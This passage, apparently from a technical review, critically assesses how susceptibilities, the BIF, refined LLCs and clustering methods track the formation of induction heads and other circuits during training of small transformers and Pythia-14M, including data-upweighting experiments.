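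The induction patterns also don't account for most of the early change. Wang and colleagues see the averages for the various patterns, including word beginnings and word endings, change rapidly throughout LM2 and LM3. A researcher looking for the steepest part of all the curves together might choose a point well before the induction heads appear.

#### The BIF in a model of the same size

Lee and colleagues also measured the BIF in a 3-million-parameter transformer, in the control run of their upweighting experiment. They recorded losses on the repeated random sequences and averaged the BIF over pairs of repeated tokens. This average generally falls over the first 6,000 steps, which means the tokens increasingly help each other. The fall is gradual until about step 2,000 and faster afterwards. The control forms induction heads at about step 7,000, and its induction score peaks near step 9,000.

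In this run, the BIF changes thousands of steps before the induction score peaks, much as the average susceptibility does in Wang and colleagues' run. The two runs are separate, so their step numbers may not match exactly.

The early values are more positive, which indicates interference. This may be because the sequences share no tokens and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. A small change in the weights that makes one sequence's tokens more likely everywhere tends to make the other's less likely. If so, the BIF could fall either because copying has begun or because this competition has weakened. A curve for the unrepeated halves of the same sequences would help distinguish these explanations, but Lee and colleagues describe one only for their experiment on Pythia-14M.

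### Public checkpoints of Pythia-14M

Pythia-14M is a better test of whether the signals work on ordinary language models, because it has multilayer perceptron blocks as well as attention and was trained on the full Pile. Lee and colleagues sorted tokens from the Pile into six classes, which were parts of words, word endings, formatting, induction patterns, left delimiters (such as opening brackets) and right delimiters (such as closing brackets). A token can belong to several classes or to none. At several checkpoints, they computed the normalized BIF between all pairs of tokens and averaged it for each pair of classes.

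#### The inflection at step 128 and the peak near step 30,000

The average influence between induction tokens has an inflection near step 128. The tokens' beneficial effect on each other then grows for about 30,000 steps, after which it seems to peak and weaken. Lee and colleagues interpret step 128 as the point when the structure behind induction starts to form.

This interpretation is doubtful because step 128 comes too early for induction heads, judging by token counts in other models, although these counts don't transfer exactly between models. Pythia's training batches contain about 2 million tokens, so the model has seen roughly 0.27 billion tokens by step 128. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the 3-million-parameter transformer, which used about 100,000 tokens per step, LM4 began at about 0.87 billion tokens.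 The closest match to Pythia's step 128 in that run is the start of the slow rise at step 2,000, or about 0.2 billion tokens.

Another possible explanation is how the class is defined. Lee and colleagues count a token as part of an induction pattern if the same pair of tokens occurred earlier in the context, and their definition doesn't exclude common pairs. A repeated "of the" would therefore qualify, although a model can predict it from bigram frequencies alone. Networks learn those frequencies very early, so the influence between such tokens should change early too. Removing common pairs from the class, as Wang and colleagues do, would show how much of the inflection remains.

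Lee and colleagues later describe steps 1,000 to 10,000 as the critical phase for induction. The timing of the inflection is also imprecise, because Pythia's public checkpoints are at powers of two up to step 512 and then at every thousandth step. An inflection "at 128" could lie anywhere between steps 64 and 256, and a sharp change at step 1,400 would appear only as a difference between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

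*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier evidence for the later part of the curve, using a different kind of measurement. It studied how circuits in Pythia models develop over training. According to Lee and colleagues, it found that the models begin to learn the induction circuit at about the time the BIF indicates, and that the circuit is strongest near step 30,000 and then diminishes. The agreement at step 30,000 is more informative, because two methods are unlikely to share a peak followed by a decline by chance. Since the circuit finding came first, the BIF reproduced a known result here.

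A network's response can weaken without the network losing an ability. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) tracked susceptibilities in a small network that learns to steer a mouse to cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. They slightly raised the probability of particular starting positions and measured how six parts of the network responded. New groups of positions began to produce a response as the network entered its last phase of training. Late in that phase the responses shrank again, although the mouse's behaviour was almost fixed and nearly optimal. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network continuing to simplify its internal solution. The same could be true of Pythia-14M after step 30,000, and a plot of its loss on repeated text would help settle this.

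#### Delimiters

Very early in training, learning about left delimiters helps the model predict right ones, and vice versa. The influence soon changes sign, and the harm grows as the model learns to distinguish the two. This resembles the pattern for the dog and the sparrow in the linear network. At first the model may treat all brackets alike, as punctuation that belongs in certain texts, so learning about one helps with the other. Later it has to predict whether a bracket opens or closes, and raising the probability of ")" lowers that of "(".

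Left delimiters also come to have influence patterns similar to those of tokens inside words, while right delimiters come to influence word endings. This fits ordinary text, where a closing bracket often follows the end of a word.

The class average hides differences between bracket shapes. Lee and colleagues divided the delimiters by shape as well as direction, which gives eight classes. They found that the opening and closing versions of curly, square and angle brackets come to help each other during training, but those of parentheses don't. Left and right delimiters can still harm each other on average. For example, if a quarter of all left–right pairs have the same shape and an influence of −0.1, and the rest have +0.1, the average is +0.05. A change in this average could mean that the model treats brackets in general differently, or that only one group changed.

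#### Predicting a token's class from its neighbours

The nearest-neighbour test that Lee and colleagues used to choose their sampler settings also shows whether the influence between individual tokens reflects the classes at all. It scores each class by dividing its count among a token's 30 nearest neighbours by its overall frequency, then predicts the class with the highest score. For example, if 12 of the neighbours are word endings, which make up 20% of all tokens, that class scores 12/0.20 = 60. If another 9 are right delimiters, which make up 5% of all tokens, that class scores 9/0.05 = 180, so the test predicts a right delimiter.

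Recall for each class (the share of its tokens that the test identifies correctly) generally improved over training. By the end, every class's recall was higher than the class's frequency, which is the recall expected from random guessing.

Zero is the wrong baseline for this test, however, because dividing by frequency favours rare classes. Suppose there are two classes, with frequencies of 5% and 95%, and the 30 neighbours are random. The test predicts the rare class whenever at least two neighbours belong to it, which happens 45% of the time. The rare class therefore has a recall of 45% and a plotted value of +0.40, while the common class gets −0.40. With six classes that don't cover all tokens, several could score above zero by chance. Shuffling the influence values and repeating the test would give a proper baseline.

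The improvement over training is better evidence than the final level, because the advantage for rare classes is about the same at every checkpoint. The result for induction patterns would also be stronger evidence than the result for brackets. A method that only groups identical tokens would recognize brackets but not induction patterns, which almost any token can complete.

### Pythia-14M saved every 100 steps

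On the retrained Pythia-14M, whose checkpoints run to step 20,000, Lee and colleagues used the repeated random sequences instead of the loosely defined class of induction tokens. They counted tokens in the second half of each sequence as repeated and those in the first half as unrepeated. At each checkpoint, they averaged the correlations between token losses on different sequences over three groups of pairs: repeated with repeated, unrepeated with unrepeated, and unrepeated with repeated.

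The correlation between repeated tokens jumps, peaks and then stabilizes. The other two groups show no such change. Because Lee and colleagues plot correlations without the BIF's minus sign, the rise means that upweighting one repeated token would increasingly help the model predict another.

The controls make this the most convincing of the BIF results. A drifting chain, a change in the scale of the gradients or a general shift in how the model handles random text should also affect unrepeated tokens. The results for all three groups also come from the same draws of the weights, so an unrepresentative chain can't easily explain the difference between them.

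Such comparisons within a checkpoint are safer than comparisons between checkpoints. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which also computes local BIFs along a training run, compares the influence of an original training response with that of a rewritten one at each checkpoint, then checks whether the difference persists. It doesn't treat absolute values from different checkpoints as directly comparable. For Pythia-14M, the corresponding gap is between the repeated and unrepeated groups, and a researcher could plot it as a single curve.

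If the theory of two competing phases is right, the jump should be a temporary peak when the sampler reaches both phases, and a step from one level to another when it stays in one. A sudden rise that peaks and then stabilizes could combine the two, but a local change could also produce it. For instance, the shared variation might be greatest while small changes in the weights still have large effects on the copying mechanism.

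#### Which changes first

Lee and colleagues also measured the induction score of every head. They write in the text that the score starts to rise just before the BIF jumps, but in the caption of the same plot they write that the two rise together. Either way, the BIF gives no advance warning of induction heads in this run, and the induction score reveals them at least as early without any sampling.

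A calculation shows why a correlation might lag behind. Suppose random changes in the weights alter the strength of copying by a fixed percentage. The shared variation in two losses is then proportional to the strength of copying, and the shared variance is proportional to the square of that strength. Suppose also that the shared variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 once the mechanism is complete, and that each loss has independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.1.

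| Strength of copying, relative to its final value | Correlation between the two losses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

If the induction score grew in proportion to the strength of copying, it would have reached 30% of its final value while the correlation was still at 17% of its own. Early on, a correlation of 0.01 would also be hard to distinguish from noise. The attention pattern may even form before copying affects the loss, because a head can attend to the right position before its output is useful.

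This appears to conflict with the 3-million-parameter control, in which the BIF fell quickly from step 2,000, long before the highest induction score. The two experiments measure the lead differently. For Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues compare when the two curves start to rise. For the smaller model, they compare the start of a faster decline in the BIF with the formation and peak of the heads, and a gradual precursor will always precede a peak. The architectures and run lengths also differ. Until someone defines the onset of each curve in advance and applies the same rule to several runs, the evidence doesn't support a claim that the BIF detects induction heads early.

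The repeated sequences also allow a test that takes less compute. Once a model can copy, its loss on the second half of a sequence drops below its loss on the first half, which one forward pass per checkpoint is enough to show. The BIF adds evidence that different sequences depend on the same weights. A drop in loss alone doesn't establish this, since the model could in principle have learned to repeat different tokens by different means.

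### Studies from 2026 on larger models

Researchers have since tracked related quantities in models with about a billion parameters, though not always with data-response signals. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) measured attention heads directly in three such models, at ten log-spaced checkpoints each. It used synthetic induction text to find heads that respond selectively to repetition, then switched off groups of heads to test what they do. It also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that give most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. In the models trained on the DCLM data set, the two kinds of heads emerged at training token counts 10 to 20 times apart, one gradually and the other abruptly.

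That result matters for applying the BIF or susceptibilities at this scale. Attention can reorganize for reasons unrelated to induction, so a general change in the response of attention heads wouldn't show that an induction circuit had formed. Ten checkpoints are also few for judging how sharp a change is. If they were evenly spaced on a log scale over a thousandfold range of training tokens, each would come after about 2.2 times as many tokens as the one before, and a change that fell between two checkpoints would look like a jump.

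*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks a different influence measure across the public checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The measure estimates how much the gradient step from one training example moves the weights toward a fixed endpoint. To avoid reconstructing every step, it treats all the examples between two checkpoints as if the model had processed them at the earlier one. This approximation makes the measure practical for large models but unsuitable for locating a transition between two checkpoints. The measure also describes progress along the path that training took, whereas the BIF describes how the model near a checkpoint would respond to different data.

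For susceptibilities, Gordon and colleagues provide evidence at the same scale, but only from trained models. They checked whether the tokens in each cluster they had found in Pythia-14M were still close together according to the susceptibilities of larger Pythia models, from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters remained well separated from other tokens in every model, while random groups of tokens did not. The patterns that susceptibilities reveal in a small model therefore persist in larger ones, which is a precondition for following their development there. This result doesn't establish when the larger models learn them.

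### Findings that researchers were looking for

All the evidence about induction comes from researchers who already knew about induction heads. Wang and colleagues defined the induction class in advance, and they chose the checkpoints for their detailed comparison from stage boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues had found with the LLC. Lee and colleagues saved frequent checkpoints where they expected the transition and built probes that only copying can solve. Their method could then find the time of the change automatically, but they had already specified which change to look for. These experiments establish that the signals respond to a known circuit, but not that someone who didn't know about the circuit would have noticed it.

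The changes between delimiters were less predictable. Lee and colleagues expected from the theory that some influences would change sign, but the theory did not predict which ones. They still chose the classes themselves, and a large set of class pairs gave them many chances to find a sign change.

The finding about spacing tokens is the closest to an unprompted discovery. Wang and colleagues included these tokens as one of eight classes, without expecting anything in particular. From the changes in their susceptibilities and a map of individual tokens, they found that the model distinguishes spaces by how many other spaces precede them. Nobody has yet identified the mechanism that does the counting, so there is no measure like the induction score for checking when it forms.

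## Finding which components specialize and on what data

Wang and colleagues noticed the spacing tokens because they looked at all sixteen heads of the 3-million-parameter transformer together, on many kinds of text. They used a response matrix, a table of susceptibilities with a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. A specialized head's column should differ from the others in the rows for some kind of token. Such differences are hard to see among hundreds of thousands of rows, so researchers first search the matrix for patterns and then compare those patterns with what they know about the heads.

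### Principal components of the response matrix

Baker and colleagues standardized the matrix's columns and then applied principal component analysis (PCA). The first component gives each head a weight, called its loading, chosen so that the weighted sum of the columns varies as much as possible from token to token. The squared loadings must add up to 1. The weighted sum for each token is that token's score. Later components follow the same rule, but their loadings must also be perpendicular to those of every earlier component. Loadings show which heads respond together, and scores show which tokens they respond to. Each component's overall sign is arbitrary, because reversing all its loadings and scores leaves the pattern unchanged.

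Suppose a layer has four heads, two of them in the induction circuit, and the text consists of four equally common kinds of token.

| Token | Circuit head 1 | Circuit head 2 | Other head 1 | Other head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ending | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Induction pattern | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Word start | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Space | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first component has a loading of ½ for every head and token scores of 2, 2, −2 and −2. It accounts for 98% of the variance. The second has loadings of ½, ½, −½ and −½ and token scores of 0.4, −0.4, 0 and 0. It accounts for only 2% of the variance but contains everything that distinguishes the circuit from the other heads.

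All four heads in the example have positive susceptibilities for induction patterns, so judging by sign alone, they all oppose these tokens, the circuit heads less than the others. Similarly, in the real network, the values for induction head 1:6 on patent text shift in the positive direction on induction patterns, though less than those for the non-induction heads in its layer. The second component therefore supports a claim about heads relative to each other, which is weaker than saying that the circuit "expresses" induction patterns.

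Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each data set at the end of training and analysed the two layers separately. They interpreted components by counting how often each of six kinds of token appeared among the highest and lowest scores.

| Component | Share in layer 0 | Share in layer 1 | Heads | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | all, almost equally | word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
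| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | induction circuit against the rest | word endings against induction patterns |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | a group that includes 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5 | closing brackets, less clearly |

The circuit in the second row includes the previous-token and induction heads, as well as head 0:5, which mostly attends to the current token. The three heads named in the third row help to match brackets. Head 1:4 belongs to the same group, but its role there is unclear.

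The second component marked the circuit in all four training runs, although the heads differed between runs. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) had already identified these heads by other means in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*.

| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
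| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

### What the first component measures

A first component this large means the columns are almost copies of each other. If the loadings are equal, a share of 95.34% implies an average correlation of 0.95 among the eight heads, and 99.14% implies 0.99. Baker and colleagues interpret this shared response as word segmentation, since it separates the beginnings of words from their endings.

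Another possible explanation is that their estimate combines averages from samples of one head, C, with an average from samples of the whole network. Rearranging it gives

estimate = −Cov_C[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L] + E_C[φ_C] · (E_all[ℓ_xy − L] − E_C[ℓ_xy − L])

where the subscripts show which samples each average comes from. If varying one head changes a token's loss much less than varying the whole network does, the bracket is nearly the same for every head. The second term then adds the same pattern of values to every column, multiplied by a positive number that standardizing removes.

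The size of the estimates suggests that the second term dominates. For head 0:0 on code, the per-token susceptibilities have an average magnitude of about 1.9. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the checkpoint, the standard deviation of φ_C is the square root of the head's refined LLC, divided by nβ. With nβ = 30 and a refined LLC of 30, that is 0.18. The covariance could then reach 1.9 only if the token's loss had a standard deviation of more than 10 nats, which is larger than the 8.5-nat loss from guessing uniformly among 5,000 tokens. The second term reaches 1.9 with a difference of only 1.9 nats in the bracket.

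The first component therefore probably ranks tokens by how much their loss rises, compared with the average, when all the weights vary. This would explain why word endings, closing brackets and induction patterns score high. The network predicts them from context, so their loss rises most when its weights change. If so, a high score is not evidence that the heads oppose a token. A researcher could test this without new sampling by taking every average from the samples in which only the head varies and seeing how much of the first component remains.

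### Whether so small a component can bear the claim

If the first component is mostly a by-product of the estimate, comparing the second with it is misleading. Of the variance outside the first component, the second covers 39% in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1, compared with 14% if the seven remaining components split it evenly. The third covers 16% and 13%, close to an even share, which is a reason to be more cautious about the bracket heads.

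The match with independently identified heads is stronger evidence than any share of the variance. Eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so a random division would match the known one less than 1% of the time. Both layers match in four runs, even though the heads have different positions in each run. These repeated matches are unlikely to be due to chance, even if the component explains little of the variance.

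The loadings alone are less convincing in the second and third runs, where layer 1 has only one induction head. If the estimates for that head were noisier than the rest, the second component could separate it from the others for that reason alone. In the other runs, two or three heads move together, which noise from separate chains wouldn't cause. The token scores help to rule out noise, because induction patterns should gather at one end only if the head responds to them differently. Repeating the analysis with new chains would directly test whether noise explains the separation.

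The second component may also depend partly on the bracket in the estimate. Varying a circuit head should raise the average loss on induction patterns, which lowers that head's estimate for them. This would still indicate specialization, but it isn't the covariance the theory defines.

A principal component can also combine several patterns in the data. Baker and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the response matrix is the product of two tables, one for how strongly each data set contains each underlying pattern and one for how each head responds to each pattern. PCA recovers only combinations of these patterns, because its components must be perpendicular. The contrast between word endings and induction patterns could therefore combine two specializations on one axis.

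The largest response isn't always the most informative. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* studies a transformer that predicts 16 × 16 grids one cell at a time. Every grid contains a connected path of occupied cells from bottom to top, and a parameter h controls the density of occupied cells. Most cells don't affect whether a path exists, but they account for most of the loss. The full susceptibility to h changes sign near 0.475, the middle of the training range, which reflects only the mix of training data. The susceptibility computed only from losses on critical cells, which must be occupied for a path to exist, is positive at every h and larger at low densities. The paper interprets this to mean that paths are easier to learn at low densities. The full susceptibility hid this relationship, much as a shared response hides the differences between heads.

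### Trajectories over training

Baker and colleagues also analysed the heads' development in an appendix, using susceptibilities to whole data sets instead of single tokens. At each of 29 checkpoints, the sixteen heads' susceptibilities to one data set form a point in a sixteen-dimensional space, and the 29 points together form that data set's trajectory. They applied PCA to the stacked and jointly standardized trajectories of all the data sets. Multiplying a standardized row by the loadings then places that data set and checkpoint on a plot. (Their formula for this step subtracts the mean but leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which the standardized matrix requires.)

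| Component | Share of variance | Heads with strong loadings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 85.78% | all heads |
| Second | 10.76% | 0:1 positive; 1:0 to 1:5 negative |
| Third | 1.63% | 0:0 and 0:5 positive; 0:2, 0:7, 1:6 and 1:7 negative |

Heads 1:0 to 1:5 are the layer-1 multigram heads, which mainly help predict common combinations of tokens that may have gaps between them. The second component separates them from the two induction heads, as in the per-token analysis, but its share is much larger here. Baker and colleagues consider this agreement a non-trivial check on the earlier result, though they acknowledge that it is not surprising, because a head's susceptibility to a data set is an average of its per-token susceptibilities.

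The trajectory analysis doesn't recover the whole induction circuit, however. Previous-token head 0:1 appears in the second component, while the induction heads appear in the third, with the opposite sign to current-token head 0:5. Without the per-token result, a researcher would have little reason to group these heads together.

The loadings show which heads differ at some point across the data sets and checkpoints, but not when, which requires plotting the scores against the training step. Large shares of explained variance are only weak evidence of structure here, because smooth paths naturally produce them. For a long random walk in many dimensions, the first three components explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance.

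### Maps of the tokens at four checkpoints

Wang and colleagues used UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) to find finer groups than a few linear axes can show. Their matrix had sixteen columns and 260,000 rows, one for each token, with 20,000 tokens from each of 13 data sets. UMAP finds each token's nearest neighbours in the sixteen-dimensional space, connects them in a graph, and arranges the tokens in two or three dimensions so that connected tokens stay close and others move apart. Two tokens end up close together if the heads respond to them in similar proportions, even when the tokens are different words.

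UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than large distances, so the gap between two distant groups is a poor measure of how different they are. Dense and sparse regions can also look equally crowded. Setting the number of neighbours too low can split one group into several. Wang and colleagues used 45 neighbours for their published maps but tried values from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and discarded any feature that didn't appear in every version. They also varied the minimum spacing between points, which made little difference.

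| Training step | Map |
|---|---|
| 900 | long and thin; kinds of token mostly mixed |
| 9,000 | a group of spacing tokens has separated; the other kinds remain mixed |
| 17,500 | thicker; induction patterns on one side and word endings on the other; the spacing group touches one end |
| 49,900 | tokens sorted by kind; the spacing group is attached at both ends |

The map's length follows the first principal component, and its thickness follows the second. The first component's share of the variance fell from 98.81% at step 900 to 95.19% at the end, so the share outside it grew fourfold, from 1.19% to 4.81%. One would expect this growth if the heads were specializing, but more noise in the later estimates could also cause it.

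The thickening agrees with the rise in that component's share of the variance among induction patterns, from 2.3% to 6.4%. Wang and colleagues also plotted the scores directly and found that induction patterns had spread out along this axis compared with other tokens. The thickening is therefore not an artifact of UMAP. It can't be dated more precisely from the four checkpoints because the maps show nothing between steps 9,000 and 17,500.

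The induction circuit is harder to recognize when both layers share one matrix. The second component then mainly contrasts the layers, with mostly positive loadings for layer-0 heads and mostly negative ones for layer-1 heads. The circuit shows up only within each layer, where the previous-token and current-token heads have the highest positive loadings and the induction heads have the least negative ones. Someone who didn't know about the circuit would probably describe this component as a difference between layers. The clean separation in Baker and colleagues' result depends on analysing each layer by itself.

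#### The spacing tokens

The spacing group, which Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin", consists mostly of spaces that follow other spaces. At the end of training, tokens farther out on the fin tend to have more spaces before them, and some at its edge follow hundreds of spaces. The group still separates at step 9,000 when UMAP uses 125 neighbours instead of 45. The ordering doesn't depend on UMAP, because the heads' average susceptibilities change as the number of preceding spaces grows.

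A plot of the first three principal components doesn't show the fin. Wang and colleagues infer that the information about it is in the fourth component or later ones, each of which explains at most 0.33% of the variance. If they had kept only the components with large shares, they would have missed the fin, which they weren't looking for.

All four training runs end with a fin, but it separates from the main body early only in the first two. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate why, and they used the same four training steps for every run even though the stage boundaries differ slightly. The final structure is more reproducible than the way it develops, so the separation at step 9,000 would be a poor marker of a developmental stage.

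The network appears to have developed a structure, possibly spread over many heads, for telling spaces apart and counting them. The evidence for counting is indirect. Each additional space makes another one more likely, so a network that only became more confident would also respond to spaces in order of their number. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing spaces that the network predicts with equal confidence but that follow different numbers of spaces. They could also look for a head whose attention or output changes with the count. The tokenizer also matters because it represents many spaces as separate tokens, and one that merged runs of spaces would give the network less to count.

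### Refined LLCs and ablation

Six months before susceptibilities were introduced, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues tracked how these heads specialized by estimating each head's refined LLC throughout training. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. The researchers grouped the curves with K-means, which assigns each curve to the nearest of several average curves. The groups matched the types of head already identified from attention patterns and ablation: previous-token, current-token, induction and multigram heads. In layer 1, heads with higher refined LLCs tended to memorize more multigrams, while the induction and bracket-matching heads, whose behaviour is simpler to describe, had lower refined LLCs.

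Grouping heads by how they developed gives more direct evidence of development than a PCA at the end of training. But it requires each head's whole curve, so it can't classify a head while training is still in progress. "Multigram head" is also the category for any head that didn't fit the other types, so agreement on that group is less informative.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues changed the text used for the estimate to find out what data a head had specialized in. At the end of training, the two induction heads have nearly identical refined LLCs on the Pile, but on code 1:6 has a significantly higher value than 1:7. They therefore predicted that 1:6 had specialized further in the repetitions common in code. They tested this by ablation, disabling a head and measuring how much the loss rises. The tokens whose loss rose most without 1:6 more often involved punctuation and special characters.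 The second principal component puts the two induction heads on the same side, so it doesn't reveal this difference.

They also used the predictions of a one-layer transformer as the data, because such a network can learn only simpler multigrams. Around LM3, the heads' refined LLCs on this data began to diverge from those on ordinary text. The refined LLCs on the one-layer data then fell in the layer-0 multigram heads and rose in layer 1. Together with other evidence, this suggested a circuit in which heads in both layers jointly predict more complex multigrams.

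Refined LLCs require a lot of sampling. Estimating one on a new data set takes new chains, because the data determines the gradients that guide them. Covering 16 heads and 13 data sets would take 208 sets of chains at each checkpoint, while susceptibilities require only 17. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues can't guarantee that the estimated values are accurate in a transformer, but they have reason to believe that the estimates rank the heads correctly.

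Ablating a head needs no sampling and shows what the network loses without it, so it is a useful outside check. It can miss a head's role if later heads compensate for its absence, an effect called self-repair. Disabling a head also puts the network in a state it never encounters in normal use. Baker and colleagues show a passage of legal text in which head 1:4 has clearly positive susceptibilities on repeated phrases, but ablating the head produces no visible pattern there.

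They also compared each head's average susceptibility for a token with the head's direct effect on that token's score in the output. The relationship was very weak, and its direction varied between heads. The sign of a susceptibility therefore doesn't show whether a head directly raises or lowers a token's probability. A claim that a head performs some function for a kind of token needs evidence from attention patterns or an ablation, as the claim about head 1:6 had.

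### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Baker and colleagues don't expect PCA alone to be enough in larger models, which respond to many more patterns. In January 2026, Gordon and colleagues therefore searched the response matrix of the trained Pythia-14M for small groups of tokens, using 60,000 tokens from each of 13 data sets.

They connected each of the 780,000 tokens to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for groups with low conductance, the share of a group's edge weight that leads outside it. If the edge weights of a group's tokens add up to 100 and edges with a total weight of 20 leave the group, the conductance is 0.2. To find a group, the algorithm starts from a random token and ranks others by how often a random walk from there visits them. It then cuts the ranking at the point that gives the top-ranked tokens the lowest conductance. If this group includes more than 99% of the tokens reached,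 the algorithm treats them as part of the main body and removes them from the search. It also skips groups of fewer than 20 tokens.

This produced 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token, such as the opening parenthesis in f(x) and the one in the list label (a). Others combine different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens.

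Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A cluster matched if some feature was unusually active on its tokens but not on those of randomly chosen other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched. The features came from Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues caution against overinterpreting this figure because several features can be active on one token, while each token belongs to at most one cluster.

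This result would be easier to judge if we knew how many matches simpler groupings would produce. Many clusters contain only one token, such as a comma or a bracket, and autoencoders often have features for individual tokens, so grouping all semicolons together might produce a match without using susceptibilities. Clusters that separate two uses of the same token are better evidence, because the token's identity can't explain the separation.

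Unlike the maps of the 3-million-parameter transformer, these clusters describe only the end of training, but Gordon and colleagues' theory implies how they should develop. It expresses a token's susceptibilities as a weighted sum of the network's responses to patterns in the data, with weights that depend only on the text. If two uses of a parenthesis differ only in a pattern that the network hasn't learned yet, their susceptibilities should be almost the same. As the network learns the pattern, one cluster should split into two. A researcher could date the split and compare it with the development of individual heads.

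Suitable checkpoints already exist. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) measured attention to the previous token in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using several random seeds and 16 checkpoints per model. Most of those checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, so a study of clusters would need others from later in training. Gordon and colleagues used up to 1,920 processor-hours to measure one checkpoint of Pythia-14M, so measuring 16 could take about 31,000.

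The analysis would also need to use the same tokens throughout and match clusters from one checkpoint to the next. The simplest way is to keep the final clusters and calculate their conductance at earlier checkpoints, as Gordon and colleagues did when they looked for the clusters in larger models. Random groups of the same size would provide a baseline, which matters most early in training, when the standardized responses may be mostly noise. Starting from the final clusters would miss any that formed and later disappeared, so researchers would have to search each checkpoint separately to find those. Because the search starts from random tokens, they would also have to repeat it at a single checkpoint, with new chains, to learn how many clusters appear or vanish when the network hasn't changed.

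## Testing a detected stage by changing the data

Early in training, almost everything changes at once, including the loss, the size of the gradients and the response to spacing tokens, so a signal that changes as a circuit forms is weak evidence that the two are connected. Changing the data is a stricter test. If the signal correctly shows which data the circuit depends on, and when, giving that data more weight at that time should make the circuit form sooner. The same change at another time, or to other data, should have less effect.

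Removing the dog from the linear network's data for 100 epochs was a test of this kind, but it measured only the immediate effect on the loss. Two experiments on 3-million-parameter transformers looked for lasting effects on the induction circuit. Lee and colleagues gave the same data more weight at different times in training. Wang and Murfet changed the data from the first step onward and varied how much weight it got.

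### Extra weight in one 500-step window

Lee and colleagues trained their transformer for 15,000 steps on text from the Pile. In each run except the control, they multiplied the loss on induction-pattern tokens by 4 during one 500-step window. All runs had the same starting weights and data order, so each one matched the control until its window began.

They predicted that the extra weight would help most when the average BIF between induction tokens was strongly negative, and they measured the BIF in the control over its first 6,000 steps. They judged the outcome by the highest induction score of any layer-1 head.

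| Window | BIF in the control | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–500 | more positive, falling slowly | delayed or prevented |
| 1,000–1,500 | more positive, falling slowly | delayed or prevented |
| 2,000–2,500 | starting to fall faster | little change, though the score stays high for longer after its peak |
| 3,000–3,500 | falling fast | no separate result given |
| 4,000–4,500 | falling fast | earlier |
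| 5,000–5,500 | falling fast | earlier |

With the late windows, induction heads form as early as step 5,000 instead of at about step 7,000. Lee and colleagues write that they made five runs but list six windows, so the window with no separate result may be the one they didn't run. "Prevented" means only that no stable induction heads formed within 15,000 steps.

The results for the early windows are surprising. If the circuit forms after a fixed amount of training on induction patterns, equal to 7,000 ordinary steps, then every window in the table should bring formation forward to step 5,500, because a 500-step window at four times the weight adds the equivalent of 1,500 steps. The late windows brought it forward at least that far, but the early ones delayed it, so the total amount of training on induction patterns can't be all that matters.

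### Other reasons for the same order

The BIF ranks the windows correctly, since it falls from the first windows to the last as the effect of the extra weight improves. But any quantity that moves steadily in one direction, such as the average loss or the step number, would give the same ranking. The results fit equally well with the explanation that extra weight has a better effect the later it is applied, until the heads form.

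The turning point is more informative, because the BIF starts to fall faster at about step 2,000, which is also when extra weight stops doing harm. But this is one coincidence in one run, and K-composition also starts to rise at about that step in Hoogland and colleagues' model.

Lee and colleagues also read the BIF by two rules, basing their prediction on its level and parts of their explanation on how fast it is falling. The rules give different windows once the curve flattens out at a low value, but the last window closes at step 5,500, so we can't tell from this experiment which rule is right.

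Another complication is that they measured the BIF on the random repeated sequences but upweighted induction tokens in natural text, a loosely defined class. In an early window, much of the extra training may therefore have gone into common pairs that the network can predict without copying.

The extra weight may also have disturbed training in general. If induction tokens make up 20% of the text, multiplying their loss by 4 raises their share of the total loss from 20% to 50%. Without rescaling, it also makes the total loss 60% larger. A change this large could harm training in the first few hundred steps, whichever tokens it favours. Giving the same extra weight to randomly chosen tokens would test this, but the experiment includes only an unweighted run for comparison.

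Lee and colleagues attribute any difference between the runs strictly to the timing of the intervention, because the runs share their starting weights and data order. The intervention certainly caused the differences, but any disturbance changes training somewhat, and with one initialization we can't tell how much an irrelevant change would shift the formation time. A delay or advance of 2,000 steps is probably too large to be an accident, and the reversal between early and late windows is even harder to dismiss. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that timing matters, but much weaker evidence that the BIF is the best guide to timing, because no run used a window chosen from the loss or the induction score.

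### Random controls in the Pythia models

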